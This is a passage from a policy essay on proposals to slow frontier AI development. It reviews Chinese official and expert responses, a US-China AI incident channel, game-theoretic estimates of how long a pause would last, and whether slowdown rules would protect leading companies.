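The Chinese government has welcomed talks about AI safety but avoided promising to slow down. Two days after Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to calls for a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the essay, Amodei also asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales and wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the ministry's remarks as a reply to that part of the essay. A government that hears calls for both a slowdown and continued chip restrictions may well suspect that the slowdown is meant for China alone.

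Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also scheduled an AI dialogue for November, Huizhong Wu (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's research or let either side inspect the other.

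Chinese experts were blunter at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it over "one concern or another". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

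On December 8, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the country would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Spokesperson Mao Ning did not say yes or no, according to *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？外交部回应* (2026), a report from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. She said that countries should promptly improve their safeguards against a loss of control, and that China supports practical cooperation through the United Nations and similar bodies. Her answer leaves room for negotiation, and American advocates of pacing share her concern about loss of control. But the UN moves slowly, and Gan's game suggests that two countries with a short response window need quick, detailed inspections of each other.

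### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Critics who fear this have a good case against a long slowdown by American companies alone. Gan calculates that if those companies had no foreign rival, they would cut capability research to 0.06% of their compute under the common rule that suited them best. If they followed that rule while China kept racing, China would overtake them after about 13.6 months. The Chinese statements give little reason to expect China to slow down out of goodwill.

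The case against a moderate slowdown is weaker. American companies could move some of their compute to safety work and still match China's research speed, as long as they kept most of their advantage in chips. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls, and Mowshowitz reports that he supports three bills to tighten them. Amodei also hopes to negotiate with China, which partly conflicts with tightening the controls. In Gan's game, a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, which gives an agreement more time. But if the leader can expect 55% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the pause fails after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. Export controls could therefore make China easier to monitor but less willing to sign. They might work best if the United States offered to relax them step by step in return for inspections.

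### Would it protect the companies already in front?

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The suspicion is reasonable. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a large company little compared with its income, but they could seriously burden a small one. A rule that froze everyone's capabilities would also preserve the current ranking. Anthropic called for such rules while it was ahead and about to sell shares to the public.

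Some of Amodei's positions don't fit that suspicion well. According to Mowshowitz, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause even if they obey a federal law. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for one lenient national rule and immunity from lawsuits. Congress could also apply the rules only to developers that use more than a certain amount of compute, so that small companies could grow freely until they came near the frontier.

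That wouldn't remove the conflict completely. A slowdown fails if a newcomer can race past the companies that have slowed down, so the rules have to apply to any newcomer that gets close, which does protect the companies in front. Whether this is worth it depends on how much the rules slow those companies too. A 14-day wait is a very small burden on Anthropic, and if a law required no more than that while making entry expensive, the critics would be right. A cap that delayed the intelligence explosion by a year would burden the leading companies far more and would be hard to explain as a way of protecting their profits.
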